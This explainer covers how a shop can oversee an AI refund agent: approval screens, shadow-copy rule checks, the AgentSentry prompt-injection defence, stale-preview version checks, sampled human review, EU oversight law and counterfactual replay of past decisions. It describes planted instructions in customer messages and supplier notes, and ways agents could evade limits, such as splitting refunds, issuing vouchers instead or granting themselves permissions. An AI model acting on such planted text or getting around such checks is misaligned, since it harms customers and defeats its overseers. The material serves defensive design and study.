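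That range reflects only random variation, so the screen also has to show what the branches didn't test. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems mark a passing check with a yellow question mark instead of a green tick if the simulator can't produce the harm being checked for, such as a misdelivered email.

Users like links to evidence and find errors faster with them, but the links can also reassure people who don't open them. Some participants in the Magentic-UI studies accepted a wrong answer because they could see that supporting evidence existed, and some looked at only one of several screenshots. The shop should therefore show the decisive line of the payment record on the screen and link to the rest. Each link should open the original record, because a summary by the agent would only repeat the agent's mistake. It should open at the relevant place and show when the record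 was copied.

The link to the single overpayment in the second column may be the most useful. It should open that continuation at the point where the agent has read about the €50 and is about to pay €134 anyway.

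## Approving, changing or refusing the action

The operator has now seen what happens to the €134 in each branch. She can allow the payment, refuse it or change it, for instance to €84. Her click is only one part of the procedure, because the system has work to do before it asks her and again before any money moves:

1. Decide whether the action needs her approval at all.
2. Apply the action to a *shadow copy*, a separate copy of the data, and check the result against the shop's rules.
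3. Show her the consequence, with simulated branches if they add anything.
4. If she changes the action, go back to step 2, since nobody has checked the new version.
5. Tie her approval to the exact action she saw.
6. Check that the facts behind the preview still hold.
7. Commit the action in the same operation as that check, so that nothing can change in between.

### Which actions need approval

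Whether an action needs approval depends on how easily someone can undo it, whom it reaches and how much harm a mistake would do. Looking up a payment changes nothing, and a colleague can delete a wrong internal note. An email to a customer reaches someone outside the shop, and nobody can take it back.

People's preferences seem to follow this pattern. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students used an agent for five everyday tasks. They most wanted it to ask before emailing a professor (4.65 out of 5), although the researchers had rated that task's stakes as only moderate. Checking which version of an assignment to hand in had higher stakes, but the students could verify the answer themselves, and they felt less strongly about being asked. Because only one task involved sending an email, the study doesn't show whether they minded more that the email was irreversible or that the professor would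 see it.

The shop can roughly calculate whether a review is worth its cost. Suppose a mistake has probability *p* and costs *L*, the operator catches a fraction *d* of mistakes, and each review costs *c*. A review is worthwhile if *p* × *L* × *d* is greater than *c*. If 2% of refunds are €50 too high and she catches half of them, a review saves €0.50 on average. A minute of her time at €24 an hour costs €0.40, so the review is barely worthwhile, and it wouldn't be for a €5 voucher.

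A limit on refunds without approval has to cover the total per order. Otherwise, an agent that can refund up to €20 at a time could pay out €134 in seven instalments. The limit also has to cover every tool with the same effect, or the agent could issue a voucher instead.

### Checking the result on a shadow copy

The shop can catch the overpayment without simulating any future. The system adds the €134 to the shadow copy's payment records, which already contain the €50. The total of €184 exceeds the order's €134 refund limit, so the system rejects the payment before the operator sees it.

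Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested this kind of check. *Runtime verification* means checking a system's behaviour against written rules while it runs. Their program sits between an agent and its tools. It applies each requested action to a shadow copy of a simulated world, checks the rules and rolls the change back. It then commits the action only if the rules permit it.

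The rules have to take earlier steps into account. In the paper's main example, an agent planning medical evacuations obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line and amends the cargo list. The cargo field still looks harmless, but the free text mentions ammunition. The aircraft is then due to cross the line. Each step is acceptable by itself, but a marked medical aircraft may not carry ammunition across.

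The program checks where things are or could go, what happened earlier and when, and what the text says. Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless sequences for medical evacuation. Without checks, all nine attacks succeeded. Any one kind of check alone let 78% of the attacks through, and the best pair let 33% through. All three together stopped every attack and refused none of the harmless sequences. A simpler guard that looked at each action in isolation missed two thirds of the attacks and refused a third of the harmless sequences.

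The program stopped all nine attacks, but with so few tests its true miss rate could be as high as 30%. It also made no mistakes in 400 randomly varied scenarios, but these used the same kinds of attack, and the researchers had designed both the attacks and the rules. The text check is only a fixed list of words, which an attacker could avoid by rephrasing. The program therefore treats a word match as a presumed violation, and the organisation can choose whether to block such cases or send them to a person.

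Kekatos and colleagues also measured how refusals affected deliveries. In 400 simulated evacuations, a simple planning program chose the fastest hospital without knowing the rules on sharing patient records. It broke the rules in 77% of runs without checks and in none with them, but the checks reduced completed deliveries from 100% to 85%. In the 60 runs the program abandoned, no permitted destination was within reach, so refusing was correct. In the other 248 runs with a refusal, it used the stated reason to find a permitted way to deliver the record. The shop should likewise tell its agent "€50 already refunded on this order" rather than just "refused", because without the reason the agent may try to issue a voucher instead.

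The drawbacks were less predictable when the planner was a small language model. The model broke the rules in 6 of 12 attacked runs without the checks and in none of 12 with them. But the program also refused an average of 4.6 actions per run when there was no attack.

The gaps in the checks may be the most useful finding for the shop. Three tools could put a patient record in a forbidden place without triggering the location rule. The agent could also grant itself permission to release a record, and then release it. Kekatos and colleagues closed these gaps and added a test that tries to break the rule with every tool that can place a record. The shop could run a similar test by trying to overpay an order with every tool that moves money or issues credit. It should also make sure only the operator's account can record an approval.

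This shadow copy shows only the immediate effect of one action, so it can't show, for example, that the agent will send a misleading email two steps later. It also enforces only the rules someone thought to write, so the operator may still need simulated branches for unfamiliar actions.

### Testing whether outside text is driving the action

Some actions are suspicious because of what prompted them. Suppose the customer's message again contains a planted instruction, this time to refund the full €670. If the agent proposes this refund, it may have misunderstood the policy, or it may be obeying the instruction.

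Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, use replay to tell the difference. Whenever a tool returns outside text, AgentSentry saves a snapshot. Before the next action takes effect, it lets the model propose an action under up to four conditions and carries out none of the proposals. In two of them, a fixed probe replaces the user's task and asks whether the text is trying to control the agent. If so, the probe has the model quote the passage and name the action it leads to. AgentSentry then removes the quoted passage and repeats both conditions. In the refund case, the results might look like this:

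| | Message as received | Message without the quoted passage |
|---|---|---|
| **The shop's task** | Refund €670 | Refund €134 |
| **The probe** | Passage found, leads to a €670 refund | No passage found |

The top row is the main test. The task is the same in both cells, so if removing the passage changes the action, the passage probably caused the original action. The bottom row confirms that AgentSentry removed the right text. If the action changes in both rows, AgentSentry keeps the cleaned message and lets the agent continue from there. It also raises an alarm if outside text gains influence over three successive decisions, or if the agent later proposes an action that an earlier probe had flagged.

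Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated travel, office, banking and messaging tasks. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 26–39% of cases on average, depending on the model. With AgentSentry, none succeeded, and the agents still completed 76% of the attacked tasks. AgentSentry intervened needlessly in 2–5% of tasks without an attack. MELON, another defence, replays the run with the user's task hidden. It also stopped nearly all attacks on GPT-4o, but the agent completed only 30% of the attacked tasks, compared with 74% under AgentSentry.

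The AgentSentry tests used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, which are far behind current models, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents or attacks. The method also depends on the probe. If the model doesn't recognise the planted instruction, AgentSentry removes nothing and the main test has nothing to compare. AgentSentry also used only one replay per condition, which is too few to rule out that the proposal changed by chance.

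AgentSentry wouldn't catch the original €134 overpayment, because no outside text caused that mistake. Removing parts of the customer's message wouldn't bring up the €50.

### Four screens for the same decision

When automatic checks are inconclusive, the operator has to judge the action herself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much the approval screen affects that judgement.

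In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted and the file name looks normal, so only the file's origin shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

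The researchers' own screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's restriction verbatim and the exact tool, file and recipient. Above the buttons, it displays a statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It highlights the recorded events behind this statement, and the reviewer can open them. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction.

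Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, restriction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
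| Consent Ledger (same facts as the log) | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when reviewers saw the log instead of the short description. They fell by another 8.3 points with the Ledger, which added no facts, but this further drop could be due to chance. After adjustment for differences between reviewers and scenarios, the estimated drop was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. Reviewers also decided about five seconds faster with the Ledger. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

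Legitimate approvals fell slightly with each fuller screen, which matters more in normal work than in the experiment. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved at the rates in the table, those using the Ledger instead of the short description would stop about three more unsafe requests and refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm each mistake would cause. Needlessly refusing a refund may cause only a short delay, whereas sending an email with someone else's address in it could do far more harm.

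The facts on the Ledger's screen come from a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and tracks which files derive from which. The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as unknown. In a separate test, the researchers used it as a gate that blocks violations and unknown cases without asking anyone. They ran one small model through 120 attacked runs in which a simulated approver allowed everything. Harmful actions took effect in 43.3% of runs without the gate and in 5.0% with it. For another small model, they fell from 58 runs to 7. With the gate, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. But when part of the event record was missing, the gate blocked so many unknown cases that only 76.7% of harmless runs succeeded.

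The Ledger combines past events with the action awaiting approval, but doesn't predict later steps. For the refund, it could show that the €134 comes on top of an earlier €50 if the evidence includes the payment records, but it couldn't show what the agent would do after a refusal.

### When the preview goes stale

The operator's preview is accurate only for the moment when the system copied the records. Suppose she decides to commit one of the good continuations, which pays the remaining €84, while a colleague is on the phone with the same customer:

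| Time | Event | Order version | Already refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42 | The system copies the records and starts the branches | 7 | €50 |
| 10:46 | The colleague refunds €30 for the delay | 8 | €80 |
| 10:47 | The operator approves €84 | 8 | €80 |

The preview was correct when she began reading, and nothing on her screen has changed since. But paying €84 now would bring the total to €164, which is €30 too much.

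A version number catches this. The database adds one to the order's version whenever anyone changes the order or its payments. The preview remembers that it used version 7, and the commit goes through only if that is still the current version:

```
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 84, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 5512 AND version = 7
```

The order is now at version 8, so the command matches no row and changes nothing. The system discards the approval, makes a new copy and calculates the correct payment of €54. The operator then has to approve the new amount.

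The check and the change have to be a single operation. If the program read the version and made the payment in separate steps, the colleague's refund could still happen between them. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a short delay can cause one when an agent controls a computer by clicking. If the page reloads, a different button may be in the same place. Waiting for human approval lengthens the delay from a fraction of a second to minutes.

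The version has to cover everything the branch relied on, including the refund policy. If payments are in a separate table and don't change the order's version, the colleague's €30 goes unnoticed. If every edit to a delivery note changes the version, the operator will have to keep approving the same refund unnecessarily. A preview may also depend on something not being there. For example, a branch that found no earlier refunds is out of date as soon as someone adds one.

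The approval should name the tool, order, amount, recipient and version. If the agent changes any of these, the approval no longer applies. The Ledger's gate binds approvals to the reviewed details in the same way.

Because the shop's database can't control the payment service, the system first reserves the €84 in the database, using the version check, and then sends the payment with a fixed reference number. If the connection fails, ordinary software rather than the agent should repeat the request, so that the number stays the same and the payment service recognises the duplicate.

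Some information, such as the courier's tracking page or the customer's mood, has no version number. The system can instead reread the page just before the commit, check for new messages and let the approval expire after a few minutes.

### Actions that nobody can rehearse or undo

A shadow copy can show that an email would go to the right address, but not how the customer will react. The shop can still limit the damage from a bad reaction in several ways.

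**Drafts** separate preparing an action from carrying it out. For example, the agent writes an email, and the operator reads the exact text before it is sent. The system should then send that same text, because the agent may change it if it writes the email again.

**Delays** make an irreversible action reversible for a short time. If the shop holds emails for fifteen minutes, the operator can stop one when she sees that the payment failed. A delay helps only if someone or something checks the action during it. The facts can also change during the delay, so the system has to repeat its version check at the end.

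**Staged release** limits how many people a mistake can reach. Suppose the agent is about to send a €10 credit to 2,000 customers, and 1% of the credits would go to the wrong account. If the shop sends 20 first, there is only an 18% chance that at least one goes to the wrong account. If it then sends another 200, that chance rises to 89%, but on average only about two credits will have gone to the wrong account, compared with 20 if the shop had sent all 2,000. The shop has to wait long enough between stages for customers to complain.

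**Compensating actions** repair an effect that the shop can't undo. If the shop has already paid the €134, it could ask for €50 back or deduct it from a future credit. The customer may refuse, and will be annoyed either way. This request needs its own approval, so it makes sense to decide on it before making the original payment. If no acceptable compensation exists, the operator needs stronger evidence before she approves the payment.

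The system should also reserve the money first, then pay, and send the confirmation email last. If the payment fails, the shop can release the reservation and won't have promised money that never arrives.

### More prompts than anyone can read

People soon get used to prompts that they nearly always approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* predicts that this will become the dominant risk once unsafe requests are rare. Half the requests in its experiment were unsafe, which gave reviewers good reason to stay alert, so its error rates may understate those in normal work.

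The shop can show operators fewer prompts by letting fixed rules decide the clear cases. To check how often operators miss errors, it can also include a few requests it knows are wrong, with the commit switched off so that approving them has no effect. An operator who approves 5 of 20 such requests is currently missing about a quarter of them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to use much less human time. Whenever the system needs a person's verdict, it does the following:

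1. It makes a random draw that has a small chance of selecting the decision for human review.
2. If the draw selects the decision, the system sends it to a person with the relevant context. The person can take a long time over it, and the answer can arrive after the action.
3. Whether or not the draw selects the decision, the system predicts what the person would say if asked, and acts on that prediction.
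4. The real verdicts provide training data and show how good the predictions are.

The predictor mustn't know the result of the draw. Otherwise it could be accurate on the reviewed cases and careless with the rest.

Using a predictor of reviewers' judgments lets people review a few decisions thoroughly without making the system wait. If the predictor is good, any remaining failure is one a human reviewer would also have allowed, but a weak predictor will miss things a person would have caught. The system must also have no motive to avoid oversight, or it could find ways around the predictor, as it could with most other safeguards.

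The sampling rate has to suit the number of decisions. At Christiano's example rate of 0.001%, the shop, with 500 refunds a month, would review about one every 17 years. At 5%, it would review 25 a month. If the predictions matched the operator's verdict in all 25, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 11%. After a year of perfect agreement, the upper limit on that rate would be about 1%.

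The predictor also learns the reviewers' blind spots. If it is trained on verdicts from operators who saw only the figure €134 and two buttons, it will predict approval. The shop should train it on verdicts from people who had the payment records and enough time. Even then, a verdict that arrives after an irreversible action can't undo it. A sensible compromise is for the shop to use predictions for small, reversible actions, review a random sample of those actions, and keep real approval points for large refunds and unusual emails.

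### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A parcel-refund agent probably isn't one. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

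- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

When certain systems identify someone remotely by their face or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

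The article doesn't require a simulated preview, a replay or approval before each action. An approval point with a good screen could help a provider meet several of the article's requirements. A safe stop is harder to provide when an agent has reserved a payment but not yet sent it, because the system has to complete or release the reservation.

As of December 2026, Article 14 is law but doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act's schedule in July, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new schedule covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into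 products.

### Whether people can do the oversight that rules assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world and compares their assumptions with research on how people use algorithms. It concludes that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies call for.

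Green also argues that such policies do harm. A human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision.

The AI Act arguably takes some of the research into account. Article 14 mentions over-reliance, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists a duty for organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But knowing about over-reliance doesn't prevent it. In the Ledger experiment, people approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests even with the best screen.

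A better reply is that whether human oversight works depends on the task and the tools. Many of Green's examples involve predictions about people, such as whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. A judge can't check such a prediction when making the decision, whereas the shop's operator can check for an earlier €50 refund. In the Ledger experiment, reviewers with the most basic screen approved more than twice as many unsafe requests as those with the most detailed one. Automatic gates can also handle many of the checks, so that safety depends less on one person's attention.

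These replies don't fully answer Green, who doesn't want to abolish human oversight or ban algorithms. Green would require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it, even with a person in charge.

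A private shop can apply the same standard of evidence to its refund agent without needing a public vote. The trial of the three screens on past tickets would provide some of that evidence. If operators using the best screen still approve a third of the overpayments, the shop should lower the amount the agent can pay rather than add another prompt.

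## Replaying a past decision for an investigation or an appeal

Suppose the agent paid the correct €84 and explained the deduction by email, and the customer closed their account the same evening. A colleague thinks a phone call would have prevented this. The operator could restore that day's snapshot, override the email with a phone call and run twenty continuations with a simulated customer. This would give her a forecast for customers in that position, much as UK AISI's replays showed how often Mythos 5 would continue its attack. But the colleague's claim is about this one customer, and the forecast doesn't use what their leaving revealed about them.

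### Pearl's three steps

To check the claim, the operator has to keep that day's chance events the same and change only the action. The shop may have saved the agent's random draws, but nobody recorded the customer's state of mind, so the operator has to infer it.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who worked out much of the mathematics of cause and effect, described a three-step method for doing this. Suppose the shop once phoned a random half of the customers in such disputes. Of those it phoned, 90% stayed, compared with 60% of the others. If we assume for now that a call never drives anyone away, then 60% of customers stay either way, 30% stay only if phoned, and 10% leave either way.

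1. **Infer the hidden circumstances.** This customer got no call and left, so they can't belong to the 60% who stay either way. Of the other 40%, three quarters would have stayed after a call.
2. **Change the action.** Replace the email with a call, but keep what the first step established about the customer.
3. **Predict the outcome.** The chance that this customer would have stayed is 75%.

The 90% figure is a forecast for the next customer, so a colleague who quotes it for this case overstates what the call would have done.

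A counterfactual probability can also be higher than the forecast. *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making* (Tsirtsis, 2025) gives the example of an office worker who has a productive day only if they get up early, eat breakfast and aren't interrupted. They get up early 90% of the time, and 90% of days are free of interruptions. If the employer offers free breakfast, the forecast chance of a productive day is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. But on a past day when the worker got up early, skipped breakfast and got little done, free breakfast would have made the chance 90%, because the worker is already known to have got up early.

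### The same data, different answers

The 75% depends on the assumption that a call never drives anyone away. Some people hate being phoned, though, and the shop's experiment can't rule out that a few of them left because of it:

| | No one dislikes the call | Some dislike the call |
|---|---|---|
| Stay either way | 60% | 50% |
| Stay only if phoned | 30% | 40% |
| Stay only if not phoned | 0% | 10% |
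| Leave either way | 10% | 0% |
| **Stay, among those phoned** | 90% | 90% |
| **Stay, among those not phoned** | 60% | 60% |
| **Chance that this customer would have stayed** | 75% | 100% |

Both models fit the experiment perfectly. A larger experiment wouldn't distinguish them, because each customer either gets a call or doesn't, so nobody can observe both reactions. Statisticians say the data do not *identify* the counterfactual. Here the data only show that it is between 75% and 100%.

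Sometimes such a range is good enough. In medical malpractice cases, the patient has to show that the injury wouldn't have happened "but for" the doctor's mistake, and civil courts commonly ask whether this is more likely than not. By that standard, the shop lost this customer because it didn't call, whichever model is right. But suppose the call had raised the share of customers who stayed only from 50% to 60%. The range would then run from 20% to 100%, and giving a single number would require an assumption.

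The problem gets worse with more than two possible outcomes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four:

| Outcome | Chance under the original action | Chance under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| **2 (what happened)** | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

A simulator might produce the outcome by drawing a number between 0 and 1, with a slice of that range assigned to each outcome. If the slices are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then outcome 2 means that the draw was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that same slice belongs to outcome 3, but it would belong to outcome 4 if the programmer had put outcome 4 before outcome 3. Both versions give the same percentages, so their forecasts are identical, but they give different answers about what would have happened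 in this case.

An investigator who replays a case with the same random seed can run into this problem without noticing. The seed keeps the simulator's random draws the same, but whoever wrote the simulator chose the order of the slices arbitrarily.

### One added assumption

The answer "outcome 3" looks wrong. The alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so why would the case switch from 2 to 3? Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. Let *p* be an outcome's chance under the original action and *p*′ its chance under the alternative. If outcome *i* happened, outcome *j* can replace it only if

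*p*′ⱼ / *p*ⱼ > *p*′ᵢ / *p*ᵢ.

In the example, this ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. So the alternative action would have led to either outcome 2 or outcome 4.

Oberst and Sontag get probabilities for these two from the *Gumbel-max model*, which chooses outcomes the way the shared-luck method chooses tokens, by adding Gumbel random numbers to the logarithms of their probabilities. To reconstruct a past case, an investigator draws many sets of random numbers and keeps only those that would have produced the real outcome. She then adds these to the logarithms of the new probabilities and counts how often each outcome occurs. In the example, the case stays at outcome 2 about 77% of the time and moves to outcome 4 about 23% of the time.

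The model gives a definite answer, satisfies the stability condition, and works with any simulator that has a limited number of outcomes and a probability for each. With only two outcomes, using it amounts to assuming that a call never drives anyone away, which gives 75% for the shop's customer. Oberst and Sontag state that no data can confirm the assumption, so an investigator should report it next to the result and, where possible, give the full range.

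The simulator may also be wrong. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They removed the data on blood sugar and diabetes from the patients' records and trained a treatment program on what remained. The program scored better than the simulated doctors on two standard evaluations, although it was much worse. The researchers then replayed each patient's case with the program in charge. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the program.

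The researchers opened the file of one of these patients. The program would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge because it had no data on blood sugar. The counterfactual was false, but it led the researchers to the right file. A surprising counterfactual is a reason to look at the full record, but it shouldn't settle the case by itself.

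### A better course with few changes

An investigator often wants to know which of many past decisions mattered most, without having a particular alternative in mind. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare what an agent did with an alternative sequence of actions, including ACTER, the program that searches for ways to avoid a crash.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best alternative sequence of actions that changes at most *k* of the original ones. This limit keeps the answer close to what happened and short enough for someone to learn from.

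The researchers tested the method on records of 73 people in therapy for depression, who each attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The records contain each session's topic, which the therapist chose from a list, and the severity of the patient's symptoms, which the researchers grouped into five levels. The model includes 11 topics, so there are over a million ways to change the topics of exactly three sessions out of 20.

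The method avoids trying them all by working backwards from the last session. Let *h*(*s*, *r*, *c*) be the best average result still possible when the patient's symptoms are at level *s*, *r* sessions remain, and the therapist may still change *c* of them. It is the larger of two values:

- **Keep the original topic *a*:** *R*(*s*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *h*(*s*′, *r* − 1, *c*)
- **Switch to the best other topic *b*:** *R*(*s*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *b*) × *h*(*s*′, *r* − 1, *c* − 1)

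*R*(*s*) is a score that is higher when symptoms are milder, and the sum runs over the levels *s*′ that the patient could have at the next session. The program applies Pearl's steps to the Gumbel-max model to get the probabilities *P*, which take account of how this patient actually responded at that point. It calculates the values for the last session first, then those for the session before, and so on back to the start. With three changes, this takes roughly 16,500 small calculations instead of a million full replays.

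Three changes to their treatment would have made little difference for most patients, but for 20% of patients the average result would have been at least 3% better. For one patient, it would have been 9.5% better, mostly from replacing sessions on questioning negative thoughts with sessions on getting active again, starting when the symptoms got worse. A psychologist who had worked on the original trial thought this made sense, because questioning negative thoughts is very hard to use with severely depressed patients.

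These improvements are probably too optimistic. At most 1,460 sessions cover 55 combinations of symptom level and topic, so many of the probabilities are estimated from little data. The method then picks the best result from a huge number of alternatives, so it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. It also assumes that nothing outside the records influenced both the therapist's choice and the patient's progress. If therapists questioned negative thoughts mainly with patients who were struggling for some other reason, that topic will look worse than it is. Tsirtsis and colleagues stress that their results don't suggest malpractice, and they didn't test whether therapists find the results useful.

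The shop would have a different problem, because the method needs a short list of possible states and the history of an agent that reads emails doesn't fit into five levels. Tsirtsis later extended the approach to continuous measurements such as blood pressure, using models in which the hidden circumstances can be calculated exactly from the record. Suppose a model adds a chance term to its prediction. It predicted a blood pressure of 90 after the original treatment, and the real value was 84, so the patient's circumstances account for −6. If the model predicts 100 after another treatment, the counterfactual is 94. The replay no longer involves chance, but finding the best set of changes becomes much harder, and in the worst case the program has to try every combination. Several such models can still fit the same data but give different counterfactuals, unless the investigator makes further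 assumptions.

### Cross-examining a program

Sometimes an investigator only needs to know how the program would have decided if the facts had been different, not what would have happened in the world. For ordinary software, she can get a proof of the answer.

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, model this on questioning a witness in court. Their method, CLEAR, and a tool called soid that implements it, work like this:

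1. The investigator picks the critical moment from the program's log.
2. She chooses which facts to vary and over what range, and which behaviour she wants to ask about.
3. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of the facts that vary, and collects the conditions for each path through the code. One path might be "if the other car signals right, go".
4. A *solver*, a program that checks logical formulas, works out whether the behaviour occurs for some of these facts or for all of them. Where it can, it also returns a specific example.
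5. The investigator adds the answer to the established facts and decides what to ask next.

An investigator can ask what the program did, what it *might* have done in at least one of a range of situations, or what it *would* have done in all of them. Because a "would" answer covers every situation in the range, it is much stronger evidence than a few hundred simulated runs without a problem, which could still miss a rare exception.

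In the main example, a self-driving car enters a junction without having the right of way. Another car is signalling a right turn but goes straight on, and they collide. The researchers trained three versions of the car in a simulator. The standard version lost points for crashes and gained them for speed, the impatient one cared only about speed, and the pathological one earned points for crashing. All three drove into the junction, so the crash alone can't show which is which. The solver's answers can:

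| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car enter the junction? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Might it have waited if the other car had signalled differently? | Yes | No | No |
| Might it have waited if the other car's position had been different too? | Yes | No | Yes |

The standard car took the signal into account. The impatient one would have gone regardless. The pathological one ignored the signal but sometimes waited, depending on where the other car was, which fits a driver trying to cause a collision. Questions about the signal took about eight seconds to answer, while questions about the other car's position took two to five minutes because the solver had to cover a continuous range.

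The researchers knew the right answers because they had trained the cars. A real investigator would see only that a car waits in some positions, and could think of innocent reasons for it. Judson and colleagues leave people to judge what the facts mean and who is liable.

Their other example is closer to an appeal. A program estimates people's health risk from their weight and height. It expects kilograms and metres but receives pounds and inches, so it calculates far too low a body mass index. For someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall, it would get 0.05 instead of about 36. The investigator asks whether any weight would have put this person in the high-risk group, and the solver finds one. At that height, it would take a weight of 147,000 pounds for the program to calculate an index of 30, so the solver's example should reveal the bug. Examining the risk model alone would have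 missed it, because the model was correct and the fault was in the code that supplied its input.

soid works only with programs that always give the same output for the same input, and it doesn't yet support large neural networks. The shop could use it on the code that enforces the refund limit, for instance to prove that no sequence of vouchers gets past it. It couldn't use it on the language model. The answers also depend on the log and the code being the ones that were really in use, which the investigator has to establish separately.

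### What the car would have done

Companies that test self-driving cars have used counterfactual replay for years. After a safety driver takes the wheel, engineers estimate whether the car would have crashed by recreating the situation at that moment, letting the car's software keep driving, and simulating how other road users would have reacted.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published early results in 2020 covering 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix with a safety driver and 65,000 miles without one. Waymo counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 29 of which happened only in simulation. People had prevented those 29, so leaving them out would have made the software look much safer than it was. But the count also depends on how the simulated drivers behave, because some collisions disappear if they brake faster than real drivers.

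In 2021, Waymo's researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and it avoided every crash. In another 39, it replaced the other driver. It avoided 32 of those crashes, made four less severe and did not change the outcome of the other three.

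The perfect score is limited evidence of skill, because many fatal crashes start with someone who is drunk, speeding or running a red light, and almost any law-abiding driver would avoid causing them. The 39 cases are a better test, but every case in the sample is a crash that people failed to avoid. The sample leaves out situations that people handle well and the software might not, so it can't show how many new crashes the software would cause. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the simulations, because the software belongs to Waymo.

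Waymo has since driven more than 100 million miles without anyone at the wheel, so it can compare its real crash rates with those of human drivers, which is far better evidence of overall safety than a simulation. Simulated counterfactuals are still useful for individual events. In 2022, Waymo introduced a model of a human driver who is always attentive and never impaired, as a standard for judging its software's reactions. In February 2026, it presented a learned world model that generates camera and laser-sensor data. Engineers can use the model to test what would have happened if a car had driven differently.

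A collision in January 2026 shows how much such a comparison depends on where it starts. A Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, while its model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been careful enough, given that it was near a school at drop-off time.

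Waymo's claim and the regulator's question are compatible because they concern different moments. Waymo's comparison starts when the child appears and assumes a human driver going as fast as the car was. The regulator's question is about the time before that, when a careful driver might already have slowed down. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, and the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before reaching the child. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 15 miles per hour and braking equally hard would have stopped within the same distance, since 17² − 6² is 253, which is more than 15².

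### Simulations as evidence of responsibility

Future simulators may be able to reconstruct an accident from a few seconds of video. Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues discuss what this would mean for courts in *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*. The systems they describe would combine video, sound and witness statements into a three-dimensional scene, then rerun it with one thing changed. No single system could do all of this when they wrote the paper.

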